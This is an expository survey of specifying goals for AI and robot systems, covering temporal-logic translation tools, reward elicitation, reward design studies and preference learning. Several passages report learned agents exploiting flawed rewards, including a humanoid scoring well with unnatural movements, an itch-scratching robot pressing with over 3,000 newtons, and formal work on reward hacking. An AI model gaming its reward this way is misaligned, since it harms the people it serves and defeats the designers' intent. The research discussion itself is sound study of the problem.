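The guarantee also assumes that new requests resemble past ones. When the researchers set the threshold on sentences of one difficulty and tested it on another, the risk rose to between 10.9% and 15.1%. Screening out unfamiliar requests brought the risk back under 10% in four of six cases. For LTL, GPT-5.2 made so many mistakes that no threshold could meet the 10% limit, so the method withheld everything.

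"Wrong" here means different from the reference formula. If the sentence is ambiguous or the person hasn't decided what they want, a formula can match the reference and still lead to behaviour they dislike.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) builds the formula in steps and passes uncertain steps to a stronger model or to the user. With targets of 95%, 97% and 99% correct, it achieved 94.44%, 96.77% and 99.24%. Users had to help with 4% of the requests at the highest target and none at the lowest. The test requests were similar to those used to set its thresholds.

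*ClarifySTL* (2026) asks the user what the request itself means. It drafts several formulas, translates them into English, and uses a language model to find where they differ and write a question about the unclear part. Sometimes nobody is available to answer. Schön and colleagues designed a small translator to run on a robot without a network connection and without asking the user questions. It picks from fixed options, so its formulas are always grammatical, but they can have the wrong meaning.

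### Judging traces with PICK

Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, present a tool called PICK, which lets people choose between formulas without reading them. It works as follows:

1. The person describes what they want, and a language model proposes several formulas, usually about four.
2. The tool merges formulas that have the same meaning.
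3. It computes two traces on which the remaining formulas disagree, where possible.
4. The person accepts or rejects each trace, or says they are unsure.
5. Accepting a trace gives an upvote to every formula that allows it and a downvote to every formula that forbids it. Rejecting a trace gives a downvote to every formula that allows it.
6. The tool eliminates any formula with two downvotes. It repeats the process until one formula with enough upvotes remains, or none do.

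When the person rejects a trace, formulas that forbid it get no upvote. If they did, a formula could win without the person ever approving a trace it allows.

Suppose the request is "whenever red is on, blue follows", and the language model proposes two formulas, G(red → F blue) and red → F blue. Without the G, the rule applies only at the first step. Every trace that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second, so the tool looks for traces that satisfy only the second. As before, the last step of each trace repeats forever.

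| Trace | Answer | G(red → F blue) | red → F blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, blue, none | Accept | Upvote | Upvote |
| none, red, none | Reject | No change | Downvote |
| red and blue, none | Accept | Upvote | Upvote |
| none, none, red, none | Reject | No change | Downvote |

The version without G now has two downvotes and drops out. The person has corrected a common LTL mistake without needing to know what G means.

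But "follows" is ambiguous. Someone who means that blue must come on strictly later would reject the third trace, where both lights come on together. Both formulas allow that trace, so each would get a downvote. The version with G would have only that one downvote, so the tool would keep it and could return it even though it allows something the person has rejected. Eliminating formulas after one downvote would remove both and show that neither fits. Prasad and colleagues tried that rule in early trials with text-matching patterns, but many people ended up with no candidates.

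If the person's answers rule out every formula, the language model may have proposed only bad ones, or the person may have answered inconsistently or may not know what they want. The person can then reword the request, and the tool applies their earlier answers to the new formulas.

### The LTL study and its comparison group

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK with 50 crowdworkers who had programming experience and knew basic logic but did not need to know LTL. Each worked on three rules about coloured lights, including the one about red and blue. They saw traces but no formulas, and ended with the correct formula in 84 of 150 cases (56%). In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL wrote correct formulas for the same rules in 104 of 240 cases (43%) and 59 of 134 cases (44%).

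However, the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while the crowdworkers only had to judge traces, and the researchers always included a correct formula among the three to nine candidates. The result therefore doesn't show that people using PICK understand LTL better than trained people do. The study also had no group that chose from the same LTL formulas without seeing traces, so it doesn't show that judging traces works better than reading a list. The candidates came from the earlier participants' answers, so the study didn't test whether a language model would propose a correct one.

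The advantage came mostly from the rule that red comes on exactly once. On the other two rules, PICK users did not differ significantly from either earlier group. For the rule about red and blue, the results did not rule out that PICK users did more than ten percentage points worse. Across all three rules, 44% of cases still ended without the right formula.

The team's other studies give better evidence that the traces help, because they included people who chose from a list without examples. One study used patterns that match text, with 50 people in each group. For a pattern of a's and b's, 22% of people chose correctly from the list alone, compared with 60% and 72% in the two groups that judged examples. For a pattern matching valid dates, all four candidates were wrong. Only 26% of the list-only group noticed, while 70% and 66% of the groups that judged examples eliminated every candidate.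 For a third pattern, matching variable names, examples made no significant difference. In a study of rules for computer access, examples clearly helped on one of three problems.

### Fewer and simpler traces with ARTEMIS

Comparing formulas in pairs can take many questions, because each answer may eliminate only one formula. Nine candidates can require eight traces. Mendoza and colleagues designed ARTEMIS to reduce the number of traces and the detail in each.

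The tool first has a language model divide the request into parts and translate each into structured English, a restricted set of phrases with fixed meanings. In one of the paper's examples, an aircraft requirement about exceeding sensor limits could mean "upon limit", which applies only when the limit is first exceeded, or "whenever limit", which applies every time. The person confirms that the parts cover the whole request and then judges traces for one part at a time. A trace about when the autopilot should pull up shows only the pull-up signal, so the person doesn't also have to follow the sensors and the pilot's controls.

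ARTEMIS also looks for traces that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so either answer eliminates about half. Three traces were enough for the nine possible meanings of the pull-up instruction. Narrowing down hundreds of candidates should usually take around ten.

The researchers compared ARTEMIS with LTLTalk, an earlier tool that compares pairs, on requirements from five sources, including a ventilator and an autopilot. ARTEMIS needed at most 11 traces for any requirement, while LTLTalk needed up to 93. The average difference was smaller, with ARTEMIS needing 1.74 times fewer traces overall and 2.52 times fewer when there were more than ten candidates.

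In this comparison, a program rather than a person answered every question. It followed an expert's formula, so it never made a mistake. One wrong answer eliminates the intended formula in ARTEMIS, whereas PICK normally eliminates a formula only after two downvotes. A person who judged each trace correctly 95% of the time would have a 57% chance of judging 11 traces without a mistake, and almost no chance of judging 93 without one, so asking fewer questions should still make the result more reliable.

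For the comparison, the researchers also added the experts' formulas to the list, which guaranteed that it contained an acceptable one. On its own, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no acceptable formula within 1,000 candidates for 14% of the requirements.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a related method that can restrict traces to those possible in a given environment. For the delivery robot, this would avoid questions about runs in which it jumps across the floor.

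### Which formulas examples can pin down

PICK and ARTEMIS start from a list of candidates. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) examines what examples can establish without such a list. A set of accepted and rejected traces identifies a formula if every other formula that fits the traces has the same meaning.

Often no finite set of examples can determine which goal a person means. Suppose a person accepts runs in which the robot delivers the parcel at step 3, 40 or 500, and rejects a run in which it never delivers. Both "deliver eventually" and "deliver within 1,000 steps" fit these judgments. Judging more runs can't rule out every deadline, because some deadline will always be later than every delivery the person has seen.

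For runs that end, ten Cate and colleagues worked out exactly which sets of LTL operators produce only formulas that a finite set of examples can uniquely identify. No set that includes "until" works, and neither does any set that combines "and", "or" and "not" with even one temporal operator. The sets that work are quite limited. One allows "and", "next" and a form of "eventually" that excludes the current step, but not "or" or "not".

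PICK and ARTEMIS can still choose between listed formulas. Any two formulas with different meanings disagree on some trace, so a finite number of traces can reduce a finite list to one meaning. But the answers can't show that the remaining formula is better than one that was never on the list. If nobody mentioned the meeting room, all the candidates may allow the robot to drive through it, and the tool wouldn't need to test this to choose between them.

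Examples can convey more information if they are patterns instead of single runs. A person could accept "any number of steps, and then a delivery", which rules out every deadline at once. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that finite sets of such patterns can uniquely identify any formula built from "and", "or" and their form of "eventually", without "not". The sets their method produces can become enormous for long formulas. Patterns may also be harder to judge than single runs, because a person who accepts one has to be satisfied with every run it covers. That is close to approving a whole specification, which people did poorly when Siu and colleagues tested them.

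## Asking for rewards and bounding the cost of not knowing them

A temporal formula separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones. A reward function also measures how much better one run is than another, and it can be very short. The delivery robot's reward function has only three numbers, one each for a step, a delivery and a flat battery. With these numbers and the model, a planner can choose an action in each of the 8,000 states.

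Three numbers are enough because a policy's value depends only on how often it makes each rewarded thing happen. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use the standard formula

$$V_r^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} f^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

where $f^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The planner works out the visits from the model, and the person only has to price them. For the delivery robot, the sum is 100 times the chance of delivery, minus 200 times the chance of a flat battery, minus the expected number of steps. Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number changes nothing, so the designer is really stating two exchange rates. A delivery is worth 100 steps, and a flat battery is as bad as 200.

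Regan and Boutilier give three reasons why people find it hard to supply numerical rewards. People struggle to quantify how strongly they prefer one thing to another. Without a compact description of the rewards, they also need a number for every action in every state. And they can confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value. A dock is a good place for a robot with a low battery only because charging makes deliveries possible. If the designer gives the robot 2 points for every step on the dock, the robot gains a net point per step there and has no reason to leave.

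### Rewards that people write by hand

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning (RL) design rewards for a small grid world. Most were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. An agent had to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. It could eat only at the food and only when it wasn't thirsty, it became thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, and it could drink only at the water. Participants had to choose just four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One of them chose these:

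| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The optimal policy for these rewards is to drink forever and never eat, even though the best and worst states are the ones most people would choose. An agent that keeps drinking at the water collects 0.3 per step, while one that leaves to eat risks a thirsty walk back at −1 per step.

Of the 30 final rewards, 16 (53%) failed to produce the intended behaviour in at least some layouts. 83% of the rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked when they were as far apart as possible. The researchers checked the rewards with a planning algorithm, so poor learning can't explain the failures. However, they used each person's own discount factor, which may have caused some of the failures.

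The transcripts suggest a cause. In 83% of the sessions, people rated how good each state was on its own, as the designer of the table above did. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over a run. This resembles the confusion between reward and value that Regan and Boutilier describe.

People also fitted their rewards to the learning algorithm they were using. Of 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had also tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person discarded a reward that gave 138,092 steps without hunger during training and submitted one that gave 1,031. A planner that computes the best policy exactly would avoid this problem, but it would still optimize a faulty reward as written.

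The study used one small task and hour-long sessions, so engineers with more time might do better. But they seem to work the same way. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight driving publications whose authors described their process.

### Help with tuning, and rewards written by language models

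One aid to designing rewards is a score for how well a reward agrees with an expert's ranking of example runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, illustrate it with a car that gets 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on 10% of trips averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward ranks the driver above a parked car, though most people would rank the parked car higher. The safe trip, the parked car, this driver and a certain crash make six pairs. The reward orders five correctly and one wrongly, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

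Eleven practitioners chose the better of two rewards for the hunger task. Given only the numbers, they were right 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. They were right 93% of the time with the score, and 95% with the score and a chart. Much of this gain probably came from simply picking the reward with the higher score. Someone also has to supply the ranking, which the researchers generated from the task's true measure of success.

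Setting the numbers from scratch is harder. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 other practitioners tuned eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20% if not. The group without the score had only five people and a standard error of 20 percentage points, so one person's reward must have worked almost every time and the other four almost never. People adjusted the weights about 50 times without the score and 44 times with it.

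Language models can now write rewards as code and revise them after seeing how the trained agent behaves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods of this kind, and two of its authors rated clips of the results. For a simulated humanoid learning to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place scored about as high. In another task, a robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The judgments of unnatural movement come from only two raters, but the force was measured. People wrote the benchmark's reward, so a better search for rewards would not have removed the flaw.

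### Planning with rewards known only roughly

Regan and Boutilier's method doesn't require exact numbers. The person gives a range for each reward, and the planner looks for a policy that can't turn out much worse than the best one, wherever in those ranges the true rewards lie. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that fit everything the person has said, the planner solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \max_{\pi'} \big[\, V_r^{\pi'} - V_r^{\pi} \,\big].$$

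When $\pi'$ is the best rival for reward $r$, the bracket is the regret of $\pi$, which is what the person loses by following $\pi$ if $r$ is the true reward. The middle step finds the reward in $\mathcal{R}$ that makes this loss largest. The outer step picks the policy whose largest loss is smallest, and that loss is the minimax regret.

Suppose the delivery robot has three policies, each with a score for speed and a score for care. The person's weight on speed is $w$ and the weight on care is $1-w$. Policy A scores 10 for speed and 2 for care, so it is worth $10w + 2(1-w)$. At first, $w$ could be anything from 0 to 1.

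| Policy | Speed | Care | Worst-case regret, $w$ from 0 to 1 | Worst-case regret, $w$ from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

If only care matters, A is worth 2 and B is worth 10, so A's worst-case regret is 8. C is never more than 3 behind the best policy, so it is the safest choice. If the person then says that speed matters at least as much as care, $w$ is at least 0.5. A's regret is then largest at $w = 0.5$, where A is worth 6 and C is worth 7, so A's worst-case regret falls to 1, the smallest of the three.

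One more question can settle the matter without the person having to state an exact weight. A and C are equally good at $w = 0.625$, so it is enough to ask whether the person's weight is at least that. If it is, A is certain to be the best of the three, and if it is lower, C is.

A more common way to plan under uncertainty is to pick the policy with the highest guaranteed value. After the first answer, that policy would still be C, which is always worth 7, while A might be worth only 6. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because it compares each policy with the best achievable under the same reward. Guaranteed value does not count the 3 points the person loses with C if only speed matters.

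Uncertainty about rewards can also be a reason to randomise. After the first answer, a robot that picks policy A with probability 0.75 and policy C otherwise has an expected regret of at most 0.75, which is lower than the maximum for either policy alone. The formula allows such mixtures.

### Choosing the next question

The full method works like this:

1. Start with a lower and an upper bound on each reward.
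2. Compute the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The same calculation gives the rival policy that would beat it by the most.
3. If that regret is acceptable, stop.
4. Otherwise, pick one reward and ask whether it is at least as high as the midpoint of its range.
5. Discard the half of the range that the answer rules out, and go back to step 2.

A simple rule for step 4 is to ask about the reward with the widest range. Regan and Boutilier's better rule multiplies the width $\Delta(s,a)$ by how often the current policy ($f$) or its rival ($g$) takes that action, and asks about the pair with the highest

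$$\max\{f(s,a),\, g(s,a)\}\;\Delta(s,a).$$

Suppose the penalty for crossing a wet patch has a range 40 points wide, but even the policy that crosses it more often does so only once in 100 runs. The wet patch then scores 40 × 0.01 = 0.4. The penalty for each step on the dock has a range only 2 points wide, but the rival policy takes ten steps there per run, so the dock scores 2 × 10 = 20. The planner should ask about the dock penalty because its score is higher.

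The person can answer without thinking in points. Suppose the designer has fixed a delivery at 100 and a flat battery at −200, and the planner needs to determine whether giving up and returning safely to the dock is worth at least 10. It can ask the person to choose between a certain return and a gamble with a 70% chance of delivery and a 30% chance of a flat battery. The gamble is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, leaving aside the cost of steps. Decision analysts call this a standard gamble. If people misjudge the probabilities, for example by treating 30% as more than it is, their answers will bias the bounds.

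### How many questions it took

Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, so each problem had 50 unknown rewards. The planner found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and one close to optimal after fewer than 50. At the end, the ranges of possible rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width. Always asking about the widest range reduced this to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly.

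A larger problem, dividing computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the combinations. When the planner chose questions to improve the guaranteed value instead, it had to ask about 68% of the combinations.

A program that knew the true reward answered all these questions. One wrong answer would remove the true reward from the set, and the regret bound would no longer hold. Regan and Boutilier list noisy answers as future work. They also say that their questions don't address the confusion between reward and value. This matters a great deal given the study by Booth and colleagues, because someone who rates the dock by how useful it is will say yes when asked whether its immediate reward is high. Comparing whole trajectories avoids this problem, because the person judges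 everything that happens in a run together.

A hundred questions is also a lot for a problem with ten states. The delivery robot has 40,000 state-action pairs, and asking about them one at a time would be hopeless if its rewards didn't reduce to three numbers. The method is most promising when the designer already knows which few things matter and is unsure only how much each matters relative to the others.

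### What a reward cannot express

Sometimes no choice of rewards can express what a user wants. Suppose a robot visits two rooms in turn and can leave the lamp on or off in each. Its user wants exactly one lamp on and doesn't care which. Let the rewards be $a$ for on and $b$ for off in the first room, and $c$ for on and $d$ for off in the second. The two acceptable policies earn $a+d$ and $b+c$, and the two unacceptable ones earn $a+c$ and $b+d$. Each pair adds up to $a+b+c+d$, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones.

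Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use a similar two-state case and the example of a robot that may go in any direction as long as it always goes the same way. They consider three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they prove that some tasks have no matching reward that depends only on the current state and action. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward.

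In practice, the lamp problem is easy to fix. The user can settle for one acceptable policy and reward "on" in the first room and "off" in the second. Or the modeller can add a variable that records whether the first lamp is on, just as the robot needed one to remember the mailroom. A third option is to use several reward functions at once, which *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the lamps, one reward could count those that are on and another those that are off, with a minimum of one for each.

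Requiring randomness is harder. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that no reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, since always playing some single move would do at least as well. A designer who wants unpredictable patrols therefore can't get them by rewarding individual actions, and has to model the opponent or add a separate requirement.

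Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, object to defining goals as sets or rankings of policies, because this leaves the agent little to work out. They start from preferences over histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a reward can express these exactly when they meet five conditions. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility:

- The person can compare any two options.
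- The comparisons never go in circles.
- Mixing the same third option into both sides never changes a preference.
- For any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

The fifth condition is that adding the same first step to two histories may shrink the preference between them but can't reverse it. The lamp task breaks this condition, since "off" in the second room is better after "on" in the first and worse after "off". Bowling and colleagues identify what a person's preferences must be like for a reward to work, which doesn't really contradict the earlier result.

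### When the stated reward differs from the true one

When a designer can't state the true reward and uses a simpler one, improving a policy under the simpler reward can make it worse under the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the designer rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though its true value is 1 and theirs is 2. If the designer rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among the eight deterministic policies.

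Allowing random policies brings the reversals back. The stated reward gives 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0.9 for always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom 90% of the time, but the true values are 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards avoid reversals only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them treats all policies as equal. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help. A policy's value is a sum of visit counts weighted by the rewards, and stochastic policies can vary those counts slightly in every possible direction. If the two sets of weights differ in more than scale, some small change raises one sum and lowers the other.

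According to an earlier theorem, any finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, has a useful reward that never reverses the true ranking of any two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies, for instance, always lie on one line, and a reward that distinguishes the two either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it. The paper also extends the argument to the planner's model, showing that over large sets of policies, a wrong model will almost always rank some pair wrongly even if the reward is exactly right.

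These theorems prove that a reversal exists somewhere, not that a planner will run into it. If the cleaning robot maximises the reward for the attic and the bedroom, it cleans both, which is a decent result. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes one based on rewards that correlate with the true one. As evidence of actual harm, Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which optimising hand-built flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

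Regret is often the more useful measure for a designer because it gives the size of the loss, which may be close to zero even when there is a reversal. But the bound on regret holds only if the true reward is in the set $\mathcal{R}$, and it won't be if the designer never thought of something that matters.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, the designer writes a reward with familiar terrain in mind, and the robot later comes across lava. The reward gives lava an arbitrary value because the designer never considered it, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

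Inverse reward design asks which true rewards could have led a sensible designer to write this one, given the environment they had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(r \mid \tilde r, M) \propto P(\tilde r \mid r, M)\, P(r),$$

where $\tilde r$ is the stated reward, $r$ is a possible true reward and $M$ is the environment that the designer was working with. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in $M$.

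Suppose the delivery robot's reward has no penalty for crossing a ramp. The designer may not mind the ramp, or may consider crossing it as bad as taking 50 extra steps, and the robot initially treats these as equally likely. If the original floor had no ramp, the missing penalty isn't evidence for either possibility. Crossing is still as bad as 25 extra steps in expectation, so the robot shouldn't cross to save eight. Now suppose the original floor had a ramp on the shortest route. A designer who minded would have seen the robot cross it and would probably have added a penalty. If such a designer would have left the penalty out only one time in 50, the chance that the designer minds falls to about 2%. Crossing is then only as bad as about one extra step in expectation, so the robot should cross to save eight.

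Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot risk-averse when it plans, so it gives bad possibilities extra weight. This keeps it out of the lava, but it may also avoid a harmless new carpet. Their assumption about designers fits what Booth and colleagues saw, since most people's rewards worked in the easy layouts and many then failed in the hard ones. It fits less well when the reward is wrong even in the setting the designer had in mind, as 17% of rewards were in the easiest layouts.

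A designer's reward is more informative when they have considered more varied environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets people write a separate reward for each environment and combines the results into one estimate, so they don't have to find a single reward that works in all of them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) uses an algorithm to choose which environment to show the designer next. With simulated designers, this led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. One revealing case was a nearly empty road with two human-driven cars, where the self-driving car crashed.

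## Learning what people want from comparisons of behaviour

A designer who can't say how bad a flat battery is, even when asked directly about rewards, may still know which of two runs they prefer. Learning from comparisons relies on this. A program shows a person two trajectories, or short stretches of them called segments, and the person picks one. After many choices, the program fits a reward function that would explain them, and a planner computes a policy for that reward function. Developers also train language models this way, with people comparing answers instead of a robot's movements.

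### From choices to rewards

People don't choose with perfect consistency, so the program needs a rule that links rewards to the probability of each choice. The usual rule is the logistic formula

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-[\,u(\sigma_1)-u(\sigma_2)\,]\big)}.$$

The left side is the probability that the person picks segment $\sigma_1$ over segment $\sigma_2$, and $u$ is a score that the program computes from the reward function. Only the difference between the two scores matters. If they are equal, each segment has a 50% chance. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. In the most common version, the score is the total reward collected during the segment,

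$$u(\sigma) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t).$$

The program looks for the rewards that make people's choices most probable. Suppose a person picks the shorter of two delivery runs 73% of the time when they differ by one step. The fitted penalty for a step is then 1. Suppose the same person also picks a dry route 73% of the time over a wet one that is two steps shorter. The dry route must score 1 higher despite a penalty of 2 for its extra steps, so the penalty for the wet patch is 3. The program can estimate the size of this penalty because the person's choices are inconsistent. If they had picked the dry route every time, their choices would show only that the penalty is more than 2.

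### What people compare

The learned reward depends on the model of what people are comparing. Suppose each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 10. Two three-step segments both start four steps from the goal. One heads straight for it and ends one step away, while the other heads in the opposite direction and ends seven steps away. Both collect −3, so a model in which people compare the reward collected predicts that they will be indifferent.

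Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead, meaning the value that the actions in a segment throw away. When actions have certain effects, the regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^{*}(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^{*}(s_{\text{end}})\Big],$$

where $V^{*}(s)$ is the best total reward achievable from state $s$. Here that is 10 minus the distance to the goal, so both segments start from a value of 6.

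| Segment | Reward collected | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −3 | 9 | 6 − (−3 + 9) = 0 |
| Away from the goal | −3 | 3 | 6 − (−3 + 3) = 6 |

The regret model scores each segment by the negative of its regret. The segment that heads for the goal therefore scores 6 higher, and the model predicts that people will pick it 99.8% of the time.

To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and roads cost a dollar or two per cell. Participants then compared pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. Guessing 50% every time has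 a loss of 0.69. The reward-collected model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. This means the models typically gave people's choices probabilities of about 54% and 57%, so the regret model fits better but still leaves a lot unexplained.

With about 18 to 90 choices to learn from, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the reward-collected model, but with about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons solely to help the reward-collected model. Without these, its policies did worse than moving at random.

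One problem with the reward-collected model is that, when segments are equally long, it can predict the same choices for reward functions with different optimal policies. Suppose the reward for every step rises by 2. Every three-step segment then gains 6, so the differences between segments stay the same and the model predicts the same choices. But a step that had a reward of −1 now has a reward of +1, and the best policy is to stay away from the goal forever. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model doesn't have this problem. With unlimited data from people who follow that model, the learned reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one.

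*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by reward collected. The program then treats each action's regret as a penalty in its own right. This can still give the right policy on the original floor. But if a move east is a mistake only because it leads to a dead end, the program learns that moving east there is bad in itself, so the robot would still avoid it after someone opened a new door at the end of the corridor.

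### Changing how people compare

A designer can try to get people to follow a preference model instead of looking for a model that fits them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* with similar grid tasks, again after teaching everyone the rewards.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Closer to reward collected? | Closer to regret? |
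|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each segment's reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it on one task, then tested another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Training is more practical, but people who had learned to calculate regret did not apply the method to a new task. They reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards, so the calculation may have tired them. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people's choices already fitted regret fairly well.

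Training people to follow the assumed model of choice more closely didn't always help the program learn what they wanted. People trained to compare behaviours by the reward collected did so, but the program learned worse reward functions from their choices than from those of untrained people. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, this happened because the reward-collected model can't distinguish certain reward functions.

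The easiest change was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" rather than "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly towards judging paths by the reward collected. In another test, the grid had tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit, so a good decision could turn out badly. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect there. The researchers designed "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to direct attention to where the vehicle ended up, but it moved people significantly towards judging paths by regret. These results are tentative, with ten people in each group, but they suggest that designers can't assume a question will have its intended effect.

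### Separating goals from beliefs

The regret model assumes that people know how the environment works. Suppose a person wrongly believes that the east wall has a door leading straight to the recipient, and so prefers a run that ends beside that wall. A program using this model will treat the person as knowing there is no door, so it will infer that they want the robot at the wall for its own sake.

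Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a score that allows for such mistakes:

$$u(\sigma) = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{\text{end}}).$$

This resembles part of the regret formula, except that $V$ is now the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The program can fit $r$ and $V$ separately because a reward counts whenever a run passes through a state, while the estimate counts only for the state where the run stops. If the person likes runs that end at the wall but not runs that pass it, the program attributes the preference to $V$. The planner then uses $r$ with its own, correct map, so the imaginary door does not affect its plan.

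In the earlier example with the two three-step segments, this model makes the same prediction as regret if the person's estimates are right. It also works if people compare only the reward collected, since $V$ can be zero everywhere. None of the three models helps if people judge by regret and have false beliefs.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the fitted rewards express the person's goals under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function captures those goals. The second is that the person judges each segment by imagining how it would continue, and that the long-run pattern of what they imagine doesn't depend on where the segment ends. They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The program recovered nearly the same reward from both,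 but needed about 15,000 comparisons of short random segments to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both segments ended in the same state, because the person's estimates of what would follow then cancelled out. Marklund and Van Roy have not tested the model on real people, so how well it describes human choices is still unknown.

### Choosing which pairs to show

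Fifteen thousand comparisons would take one person several weeks, so most programs try to choose informative pairs. A common method is to fit several reward functions to the choices so far and look for a pair on which their predictions differ. Suppose some of the functions set the penalty for crossing the wet patch at 1 and others set it at 5. Comparing a wet route with a dry one that is three steps longer would help decide between them, since the first group predicts that the person will pick the dry route 12% of the time and the second predicts 88%. Comparing two runs that each cross the patch once wouldn't help, because the penalty applies equally to both.

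Choosing pairs by disagreement can work worse than choosing them at random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared the two methods on 12 simulated control tasks. With the paper's own algorithm, choosing by disagreement did much worse on two of them.

A pair that should be informative is still useless if the person can't see the difference. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by learning from the pairs that people skip. Its program places every segment on a kind of map, with segments that people couldn't tell apart close together and clearly different ones far apart. It then favours pairs whose segments are far apart, and picks among them by disagreement. With simulated labellers who skipped pairs that were too similar, it had the highest average score in 17 of 18 tests, though some of the leads were small.

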